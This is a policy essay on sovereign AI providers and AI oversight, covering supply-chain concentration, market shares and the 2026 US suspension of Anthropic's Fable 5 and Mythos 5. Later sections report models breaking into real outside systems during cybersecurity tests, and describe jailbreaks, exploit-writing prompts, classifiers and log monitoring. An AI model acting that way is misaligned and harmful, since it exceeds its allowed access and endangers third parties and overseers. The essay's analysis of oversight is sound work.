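# Does a market of many smaller sovereign AI providers make advanced AI easier or harder to oversee?

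## What are sovereign AI providers, and what does overseeing AI involve?

Sovereign AI is AI infrastructure, models or data that a state backs to have more control over them and depend less on foreign suppliers. Those suppliers are mostly American or Chinese. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and their companies have produced virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

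A sovereign provider is a company or public body whose AI is owned, operated or legally governed within one country or region. It may be a national telecoms company that rents out computing power, a publicly funded laboratory with its own language model, or a joint venture that runs an American company's cloud software with local staff. Oversight is the ability of people outside an AI system to see what it does, test it, set rules for it, intervene, and hold someone responsible. Whether many sovereign providers make oversight easier or harder depends largely on who controls each stage of the supply chain, from making the chips to delivering the service to users.

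### From the chip to the user

The AI supply chain has the fewest companies in chip production. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, with a market share of more than 80 percent according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Nvidia outsources the manufacturing. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply.

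Data centres hold the chips by the thousand. Compute providers rent out the computing power there, and the very large global ones (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google) are called hyperscalers. Some national firms are also compute providers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes how two telecoms operators, Ooredoo in Qatar and Telconet in Ecuador, work with Nvidia on "AI factories", Nvidia's name for ready-made AI data centres. A compute provider decides who gets the machines and can measure how heavily each customer uses them, but it may know little about what the customer is doing.

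A developer is the organisation that trains a model or substantially adapts one. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds shape what it will answer or refuse. Frontier models are among the most capable at a given time, and few organisations can afford to train one. Taking an existing base model and training it further on local text costs far less. One example is SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for South-East Asian languages. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study for the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, recounts that SEA-LION began on Llama, from the American company Meta, and later moved to Qwen, from China's Alibaba.

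The host is the organisation whose computers run the finished model. It loads the weights, receives each user's request and sends back the answer. It can also keep logs, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and cut off a user's access. Google is both developer and host when it serves its Gemini models from its own data centres, but different organisations can easily fill the two roles.

Developers and hosts are most separate when a model is open-weight, meaning that others can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with hosts it chooses. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer chooses the hosts and may never learn who they are. Outsiders can test and modify the model, though Tanner and colleagues point out that outsiders still cannot fully audit the data behind it. In November 2025 the *International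 AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models lagged leading closed models by less than a year.

### A term without an agreed meaning

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did much to popularize the term "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". The following February, Nvidia defined the term as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) recounts that by May the company was describing sovereign AI to investors as a business worth billions of dollars.

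Governments and analysts have since used the phrase in different ways. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines it as a country's capacity to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which a state could have without owning a data centre. CNAS counts only projects with material public investment at home. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes a speech in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged other governments to buy American technology and spoke of infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". Partners who accept that offer choose how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, but Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain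 American in origin or control.

"Compute sovereignty" has at least three meanings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026). It can refer to where the data centre is, which country's firm owns it, or which country's firm supplied the chips. The distinction matters for oversight. If a foreign company owns a data centre on national soil, local inspectors can enter it, but a court in the owner's home country may also be able to demand the data.

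*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws on political theory to sort states' uses of "sovereignty" into four kinds: control over what crosses the border (interdependence sovereignty), effective authority at home (domestic), the exclusion of outside powers (Westphalian), and recognition by other states (international legal). A government can strengthen one of these without strengthening another. For example, shutting a foreign cloud company out of the health service increases Westphalian sovereignty, but it does not by itself give the health ministry staff who can tell whether the domestic replacement is safe. Most definitions leave safety out, but *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereign AI as a capability to govern important systems under national law while keeping enough autonomy over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls.

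### Why governments pay for it

Governments cite security most readily as their motive for sovereign AI. A defence ministry that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud has to worry about leaks, remote interference and foreign law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to provide data they store abroad, and Chatham House finds that concern about the law is growing even among US allies.

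The economic motive is that countries fear being only customers for AI while the valuable industries and jobs go elsewhere. Vietnam aims to be among the top four countries in South-East Asia for AI research and applications by 2030, and Canada presents public supercomputers as a driver of growth. There are also cultural motives. Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which have to conform to "core socialist" values, and Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. Tanner and colleagues add a diplomatic motive, since a country that builds AI may expect more influence in negotiations over the rules.

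Countries also pursue sovereign AI because they fear being cut off from foreign technology. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer by holding up its Nvidia chips. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes an "N-2 problem" in which only two of the world's N states can pursue a complete AI industry of their own, and the rest rely on access that one of those two can withdraw. The argument gained force in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models worldwide.

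Oversight is also on this list, though lower down. Stanford HAI names France and Brazil as countries that build regulatory capacity in the name of AI sovereignty. But at a workshop held in the same month as the Anthropic order, researchers and industry experts concluded that large cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or rogue AI agents had not been central to sovereignty debates. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the workshop's memo, records that many governments regard such dangers as remote compared with dependence and development. A state may therefore acquire a provider for reasons that have little to do with supervising it.

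### Five tasks of oversight

To oversee AI, somebody first has to know which models are running, on whose machines, and for what purposes. The host is best placed to see this because every request passes through its computers. A developer that does not host its own model sees only what the host agrees to share. National regulators can demand reports or send inspectors if the law allows it, and a foreign state may get information through a company under its jurisdiction. Outside evaluators mostly see what a user would see, unless they are given more access. Some sovereign products deliberately limit what the host can see. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft.

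Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and safeguard failures, both before and after release. The developer usually tests first. Outside evaluators, such as private groups or government institutes, can repeat the tests if the developer gives them access, and they need no permission if the model is open-weight. A host can test the particular version it runs, and a foreign government can test a model before its own agencies use it. An outside evaluator may not be independent. In South Korea's sovereign model programme, for example, the CNAS index lists one government agency as both a funder of the SK Telecom consortium's model and the national benchmark evaluator. Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which is one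 reason developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

Tests need a standard to measure against. Legislatures and regulators write the binding standards, which differ between jurisdictions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the EU's AI Act, China's registration regime for algorithms and the separate laws of American states. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to make risk-management practices legal requirements, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Elsewhere, the working standard consists of the commitments in the developer's own safety policy and the host's terms of use. Evaluators influence standards by deciding what to measure, and a state that exports chips or models can attach conditions to the sale. A standard may also cover less than its name suggests. SecNumCloud, France's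 highest certification for cloud services, covers the security of the cloud and the law that governs its data, but it was not designed to judge the behaviour of a model running there.

When something goes wrong, someone must be able to intervene, which may mean patching the model, adding a filter, blocking a customer, or withdrawing the model. A developer that hosts its own closed model can change it for every user at once. A host can switch off only its own copy. A regulator can order either of them to act if they fall within its territory, and a foreign state can give such orders to its own companies, with effects far beyond its borders. Outside evaluators can do little more than warn others. An open-weight model cannot truly be recalled, because the developer cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded.

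The last part of oversight is assigning responsibility. Courts and regulators need to find out who caused a harm, and they need a defendant they can reach. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie with the developer of the base model, a second developer who adapted it, the host that removed a filter, or the hospital that used it for the wrong job. Developers and hosts hold the records that would settle the question, outside evaluators can reconstruct some of what happened, and a foreign state may have to help if the defendant or the evidence is abroad. Oversight is also harder when the state backs the provider, because the regulator may be judging its own government's project. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* warns that government investment in domestic AI may enable censorship and surveillance, particularly in authoritarian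 states. The provider's users in those states have the least power to secure oversight, even though they need it most.

### What "many providers" can mean

A market can have many developers, hosts or jurisdictions, and growth in one does not imply growth in the others. If ten governments each license the same American model and run it in a national cloud, there is one developer and there are ten hosts. Eleven legal systems apply, because American law binds the developer and each of the ten countries has its own laws.

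This case affects the five tasks differently. Testing stays fairly simple because all ten copies share any flaw from the original training, so an evaluator who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them, unless a host has altered the model. Seeing how the model is used becomes harder because the usage records are split among ten hosts. The developer can write one repair, but ten operators may have to install it. Ten regulators can each set a different standard, or set none. An injured user can sue a local company, but the company may reply that the fault came from abroad.

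The example resembles real arrangements. Under the OpenAI for Countries programme, partner states finance data centres that can run OpenAI's models domestically. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, developed its own Falcon models but trained them on Amazon's infrastructure, which added a developer but no new compute provider. Malaysia has both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. Huynh (2026) observes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that American and Chinese law can therefore both reach infrastructure inside the country.

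### The two opposing claims

People who expect many sovereign providers to make oversight easier start from concentration risk, the danger that comes from many users or states depending on few suppliers. A few companies can lock customers in and bargain from a stronger position than most governments. For most of the world, the people who decide what these companies' models may do are foreigners whom local voters didn't choose and local courts can't summon. According to Tanner and colleagues, sovereignty strategies can restore democratic control and local oversight because they bring those decisions within reach of domestic institutions. A regulator can inspect a domestic provider and question its managers, and the government can write safety conditions into its contracts. With many providers, one company's failure or one foreign government's order no longer stops the service everywhere. Countries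 can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

People who expect oversight to become harder point first to the number of places to watch. Every new developer needs its own safety staff and tests, and every new host adds machines on which a model can run unobserved. If each country builds for itself, the result could be what Tanner and colleagues call "AI islands", with incompatible standards and room for regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move their work to wherever the rules are weakest. Where providers use open-weight models, a malicious user can remove the safeguards, and no supplier can recall the model. A government that has spent heavily on a national champion may be slow to find fault with it, or may want to use it for surveillance. Harm from a badly run model can also cross borders. For example, a cyberattack launched through a careless provider in one country can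 hit hospitals and power grids in another, whose regulators have no authority over the provider.

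## How independent of the large AI companies are sovereign providers today?

Both sides of that dispute suppose that sovereign providers are numerous, or soon will be. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. (The index itself, which CNAS updated the same week, lists 185.) These figures count projects rather than providers, and a provider with a national name may well run an American model on American chips. Finding out how many suppliers are independent therefore requires a separate count at each layer of the supply chain.

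### What CNAS counts as a project

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects that meet three criteria. First, the government must back the project with both a document, such as a law or a contract, and a contribution, such as money, land or computing time. Second, the project's stated aim must be to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy or culture. Third, the project must be large enough. If its budget is public, it needs at least $2 million of government money for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge by the size of the hardware or the model. Infrastructure must be located in the country or its region, but a developer can train a sovereign model anywhere.

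CNAS's count excludes the United States and China, as well as companies that sell "sovereign" products without government backing and contracts under which a ministry buys off-the-shelf AI. It includes projects that governments have only announced, some of which CNAS warns may never materialise. Each project counts once, whether it is a quarter-million-dollar adaptation of someone else's model or a billion-dollar data centre. The total of 185 is therefore a poor measure of how much governments have built, though a fair one of how many are trying.

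Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80 percent of projects in the first half of 2026. Governments are therefore adding hosts and compute providers much faster than they are adding developers. According to CNAS, only a handful of governments, including those of India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in computing, models and data. Forty percent of the countries back a single project.

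The money is far more concentrated than the projects are. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and that the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top group, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals call for some caution because they combine money already spent with signed contracts and declarations of intent, so a large promise can add more to a country's total than a working supercomputer.

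### Foreign suppliers inside national projects

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has nonetheless risen, from 31 percent when the index was released in April 2026 to 37 percent in its August update, and about half of the new projects since January have none. Some of this rise must reflect real effort to build at home, but CNAS can only count what governments and companies disclose, and its partner lists omit some foreign suppliers. Under its rules, the maker of a project's main hardware counts as a partner even without a formal agreement. Yet the entry for A.X K1, the South Korean model from the SK Telecom consortium, lists eleven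 partners, all of them Korean, even though the consortium trained the model on Nvidia chips, according to the entry's technical details. The entries for a health-focused computing centre in Spain and a university cluster in Cape Town don't specify their AI chips at all. Nvidia's true share of the infrastructure projects is therefore probably well above 45 percent, and the share of projects without a foreign supplier is probably well below 37 percent. CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

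The index covers governments. Meinhardt and colleagues looked at companies, including many with no state backing, and found a crowded market. France's SiPearl designs chips, and Japan's Rapidus aims to manufacture chips. OVHcloud in France, STACKIT in Germany and SIAM.AI in Thailand offer alternatives to the American clouds. Widelabs, Awarri and QazCode build language models for Brazil, Nigeria and Kazakhstan. Other companies advertise a "full stack" but mean different things by it. India's Sarvam mostly makes models and applications, while Britain's Nscale mostly rents out computing power.

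All of these companies kept notable foreign dependencies. Some needed Nvidia's chip designs or TSMC's factories, while others needed a partnership with Microsoft's cloud business or a model from a foreign laboratory. Sovereign Australia AI, which plans a model trained on Australian data, relies on Nvidia chips. The companies generally use "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and whose law applies to it, and they make much weaker claims about where its parts come from. They will not all stay separate, either. Canada's Cohere is acquiring the German developer Aleph Alpha, also in the name of sovereignty, so the two countries will share one company.

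The survey covered selected companies that use the language of sovereignty, not a complete list, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of vendors depend on which suppliers. The brief also has a conflict of interest, because Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the four authors consults for Google. Those companies benefit if customers conclude that local alternatives depend on American suppliers anyway. The authors state that they worked independently, and the brief also criticizes the companies' own offerings, finding that they often deepen dependence. CNAS's data point to similar conclusions.

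Nvidia gains from sales to both the large AI companies and sovereign providers. Meinhardt and colleagues found that it had led or supported AI factories in 25 countries by June 2026, and they cite reports that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. A national telecoms company that buys one of these AI factories may avoid relying on American cloud providers, but it would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch later to chips from AMD or Intel, which are also American companies.

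### Who holds the cloud market

Cloud computing is less concentrated than chips, and it is changing faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share had risen from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), then fell back to 61 percent over the following year.

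Much of what they lost went to newer companies that sell computing power mainly for AI. CoreWeave had almost no cloud business at the end of 2023, but by the end of 2025 it was taking in more than $1.5 billion a quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. It now has 2 percent of the world market. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has 3 percent, and the AI developer Anthropic has 2 percent. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

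None of this has done much for sovereign providers. Haranas names 21 companies with about 1 percent of the market or more. Thirteen are American and seven are Chinese. The only one from anywhere else is Germany's SAP, with about 1 percent. A customer who leaves Amazon for CoreWeave has a new supplier under the same government. (The figures cover cloud services of every kind, since Synergy doesn't separate out AI, and a national cluster that serves universities for free would not show up in them at all.)

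Europe has tried longest to build an alternative. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed at about 15 percent since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the growth. Those three held 70 percent of the market in 2025, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had 2 percent each. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports similar figures from a June 2026 draft text by the European Commission, with European companies still at 15 percent and the three American companies above 70.

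Demand may now be shifting towards sovereign providers. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, reports that demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts to groups led by companies from Luxembourg, Belgium, Germany and France. The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, or about €30 million a year, which is roughly 0.05% of what Europeans spent on cloud services in 2024. The suppliers selected include S3NS, Google's joint venture with the French defence company Thales, according to IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters analysis. S3NS is one of several arrangements in which a local company operates an American company's cloud software, so a contract with a "European" cloud may still involve an American supplier.

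### Base models and applications

Most governments that want a national model adapt an existing one. Of the roughly 63 model projects in the index, 25 disclose a base model, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. Models from Mistral (French), Google and Alibaba follow. Some projects use several base models, so counting each use gives different shares. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, on the blog consensusdrift, counted 36 uses in an earlier version of the data: 14 of Llama, seven of Mistral's models, six of Google's Gemma, five of Alibaba's Qwen and three of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. American companies supplied the model in nearly two-thirds of the 36 uses.

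Chinese models were largely absent from the index before 2025, but now appear in six countries. Five of these (Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE) use Qwen. The sixth, Kazakhstan, built its national model with technical help from the Chinese laboratory 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base. Chinese models give governments worried about depending on Washington a real alternative, but those governments would then depend on China instead.

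A growing minority of sovereign providers train a model from scratch. CNAS puts them at about 40 percent of model projects, although the index's own count, 21 of 63, is a third. The number has roughly doubled every year, mainly because of fear of losing access to foreign models. These developers are more independent than those who adapt Llama, because they chose the training data and can train the model again. But they can't match frontier models. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

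Comparable market shares aren't available for applications, the products that people use. Applications are probably the most varied layer, because a hospital, a shipyard and a tax office all need different things, and an application costs little to build once a model exists. South Korea has a project for a shipbuilding model, and Taiwan has one for finance. But varied applications can still depend on a single supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives under way in June 2026, six of them devoted only to education. A partner government can adapt OpenAI's models to its language and public services, but it can't inspect the underlying system or retrain it independently.

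### South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland

South Korea has the most ambitious aim. In June 2025 it announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI, and Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The state chose five teams to build foundation models and gave them funding and computing support. One team, a consortium led by SK Telecom that includes the Korean AI chip designer Rebellions, trained A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days on about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model has 519 billion parameters, which is very large for a national model, and its weights are released under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. But the training ran on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which SK Telecom bought itself. South Korea therefore has its own developers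 and can host their models at home, but if Nvidia stopped selling to it, it would still have A.X K1 and would have trouble training the successor.

The UAE spends more but owns less of what it uses. Its Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A government department owns the project, and G42, an Emirati company, provides part of the infrastructure, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud. The country will also host OpenAI's first data centre cluster outside the United States under the Stargate programme, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. It also has its own Falcon models, trained from scratch on Amazon's cloud, and another project that builds on Qwen. Chatham House says the UAE sided with the United States in return for investment. The UAE still has many suppliers, but nearly all of those it relies on for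 computing are American, so a single US export decision could affect most of them.

Switzerland chose to build a public model that it controls, Apertus, though it performs below the frontier. Apertus was trained from scratch rather than from a foreign base model, and it was designed to be as easy to audit as possible. It is fully open, meaning that outsiders get far more than the weights. The Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's models. The canton doesn't need a frontier model for this job, and it doesn't have to send the documents to anyone. A ministry that wanted an AI agent to write complex software would face a harder choice, because a more capable model would matter more for that work.

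Money explains part of the difference between these countries. India has eleven projects in the index, more than any other country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts 1,700 firms in India's sovereign AI sector, which have raised a little over $5.5 billion since 2024, an average of about $3 million each. The Abu Dhabi cloud alone has a budget nearly two-thirds of that total. CSET also finds that much of India's cloud and model development still runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. France comes closest to being a supplier itself, since Mistral is the only significant company outside the United States and China whose models other countries use as a base. But France buys its chips abroad, like everyone else. Its Adastra2 supercomputer avoids Nvidia by using AMD processors in a machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

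### Counting suppliers by weight

A list of names makes a market look more varied than it is if most of the business goes to a few of them. The usual remedy is to square each supplier's market share, add up the squares, and divide one by the result. This gives the effective number of suppliers:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. If ten suppliers have a tenth of the market each, the squares add up to 0.10 and the effective number is ten. If one of the ten has 91 percent and the rest 1 percent each, it falls to 1.2.

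In a hypothetical market of ten equally sized national AI brands, seven adapt base model A, two adapt base model B and one adapts base model C. Counting brands gives ten suppliers, but the base models have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their effective number is 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9. The sum in the brackets, 0.54, is the probability that two randomly chosen users get answers from the same base model, with the same flaws.

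The table applies the same calculation to the real figures. For chips, it uses the OECD's figure for Nvidia's share, which is more than 80 percent. Europe's cloud figures combine the three American companies, so the table gives the highest possible value, which assumes they split their 70 percent share equally.

| Layer | Shares used | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia above 80% | below 1.6 |
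| Cloud, worldwide (Haranas) | 26%, 19%, 16%, then 4% or less | about 7 |
| Cloud, Europe (Synergy Research Group) | three companies with 70% between them | at most 6 |
| Base models, by model family (consensusdrift) | 14, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 1 of 36 uses | about 4 |
| Base models, by country of the developer | American companies nearly two-thirds | about 2 |

The two rows on base models leave out the 21 projects that train from scratch. If each has its own developer and counts as one more use, including them raises the effective number of model families from about four to nearly ten. By that count the world already has a fair variety of sovereign developers, but the count gives a small research model the same weight as one used by millions of people, and nobody has published usage figures that would correct for this. Weighting by users would probably make the number much lower, since most of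 the from-scratch models are small and all of them are well behind the frontier.

Dozens of countries now have AI hosts or applications of their own, so both layers have many providers, though most of the hosts are small compared with the American clouds. Developers below the frontier are also becoming numerous. But nearly all the sovereign projects depend on the same few companies for frontier models and chips.

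The effective number doesn't measure how much power a supplier keeps after the sale. Meta has a large share of the base models, but a government that has downloaded Llama can keep running it whatever Meta decides, while one that uses OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service can lose access overnight. Nvidia is somewhere in between, because it has little control over chips already installed in a national data centre but a great deal over whether the next ones arrive.

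## What can overseers do when there are only a few providers?

Only a handful of developers make frontier models, and most of them keep their best models closed. This gives a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, power they can abuse. It also allows some kinds of oversight that would be hard to organise across dozens of national providers. Usage records are held in a few places, evaluators can return to the same firm until they know how it works, and a single order can withdraw a model from every user.

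### What a developer can find in its own logs

A harmful project can look harmless when it is split across separate requests. An attacker might ask a model to explain some code one day and to write a program that triggers a flaw in it the next, and only someone who holds both requests can connect them. Since launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It gave attacks that run across many requests as one reason. It promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

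The rule also covers customers who reach the models through another company's service. A developer can therefore add hosts and still keep track of users, as long as the model stays closed and each host accepts the rule. A sovereign provider might refuse, because many of its customers chose it to keep their data away from American companies.

A developer that can see many accounts can also detect distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic reports that it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way.

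But a developer can hold the records and still miss what is in them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. That scan used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

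The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal use. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

One company could run a search on that scale because it held all the records. If twenty hosts had held them, someone would have needed twenty permissions and probably twenty sets of software. But the fourth incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months, and it came to light because the company was preparing data for outsiders. The wider search also relied on Claude to judge other Claude models' conduct. Central records make a good search possible, but someone other than the developer needs a reason and the right to request one.

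### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure against attack. Both came out on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control to target specific AI models.

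Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, but kept its other models available. It did so because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that selective enforcement was impractical on a shared cloud service.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Stanciuc points to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had published on X two days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through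 its cloud. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued in its defence that no developer can stop every jailbreak, so it had built several layers of protection. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, pass most questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model. Anthropic set them to catch many harmless requests too, so that a small failure would usually expose only harmless material. It also used monitoring, with the 30 days of stored data, to find and stop attacks that got past the classifiers. Before launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that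 unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the British institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

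The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time,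 though the classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

### How much the order achieved

The case is a strong example of overseers' power to intervene. One letter to one company removed a model from hundreds of millions of people in a single evening. Anthropic could also make the repair centrally, by putting one new classifier in front of every user. If national hosts had been running their own copies of Mythos 5, each would have had to comply separately.

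The order removed much less danger than its scope suggests. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anyone who wanted that help on 13 June could still get it from other models, including Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no power to withdraw worldwide. Central control over one developer therefore protects people only from what that developer's model alone can do.

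These tests are also the best public evidence that the decision was poor, but they come from the company the order hurt, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government may have known something it did not tell the company. It could also argue that a short suspension is a reasonable precaution when a model with serious hacking skills is three days old, and that this suspension led to a better classifier and closer cooperation.

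That argument would be easier to judge if the letter had given reasons. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the order was sound, mistaken or political. Bove recounts that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This doesn't prove that the June order was a reprisal. But a central power to switch models off is only as reliable as the process that controls it, and this process had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown.

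Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure. A shared scale would help officials explain an order, but the companies drafting it make the products it would be used to judge.

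Abroad, people paid more attention to who had given the order than to what the model could do. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that Canadians saw the news as a sign that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, and as a warning about relying on American technology. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though he had a commercial reason to think so because Cohere sells an alternative to American models. The Stanford FSI workshop memo records that the main international reaction was concern about an American "kill switch", which strengthened the case for sovereign AI.

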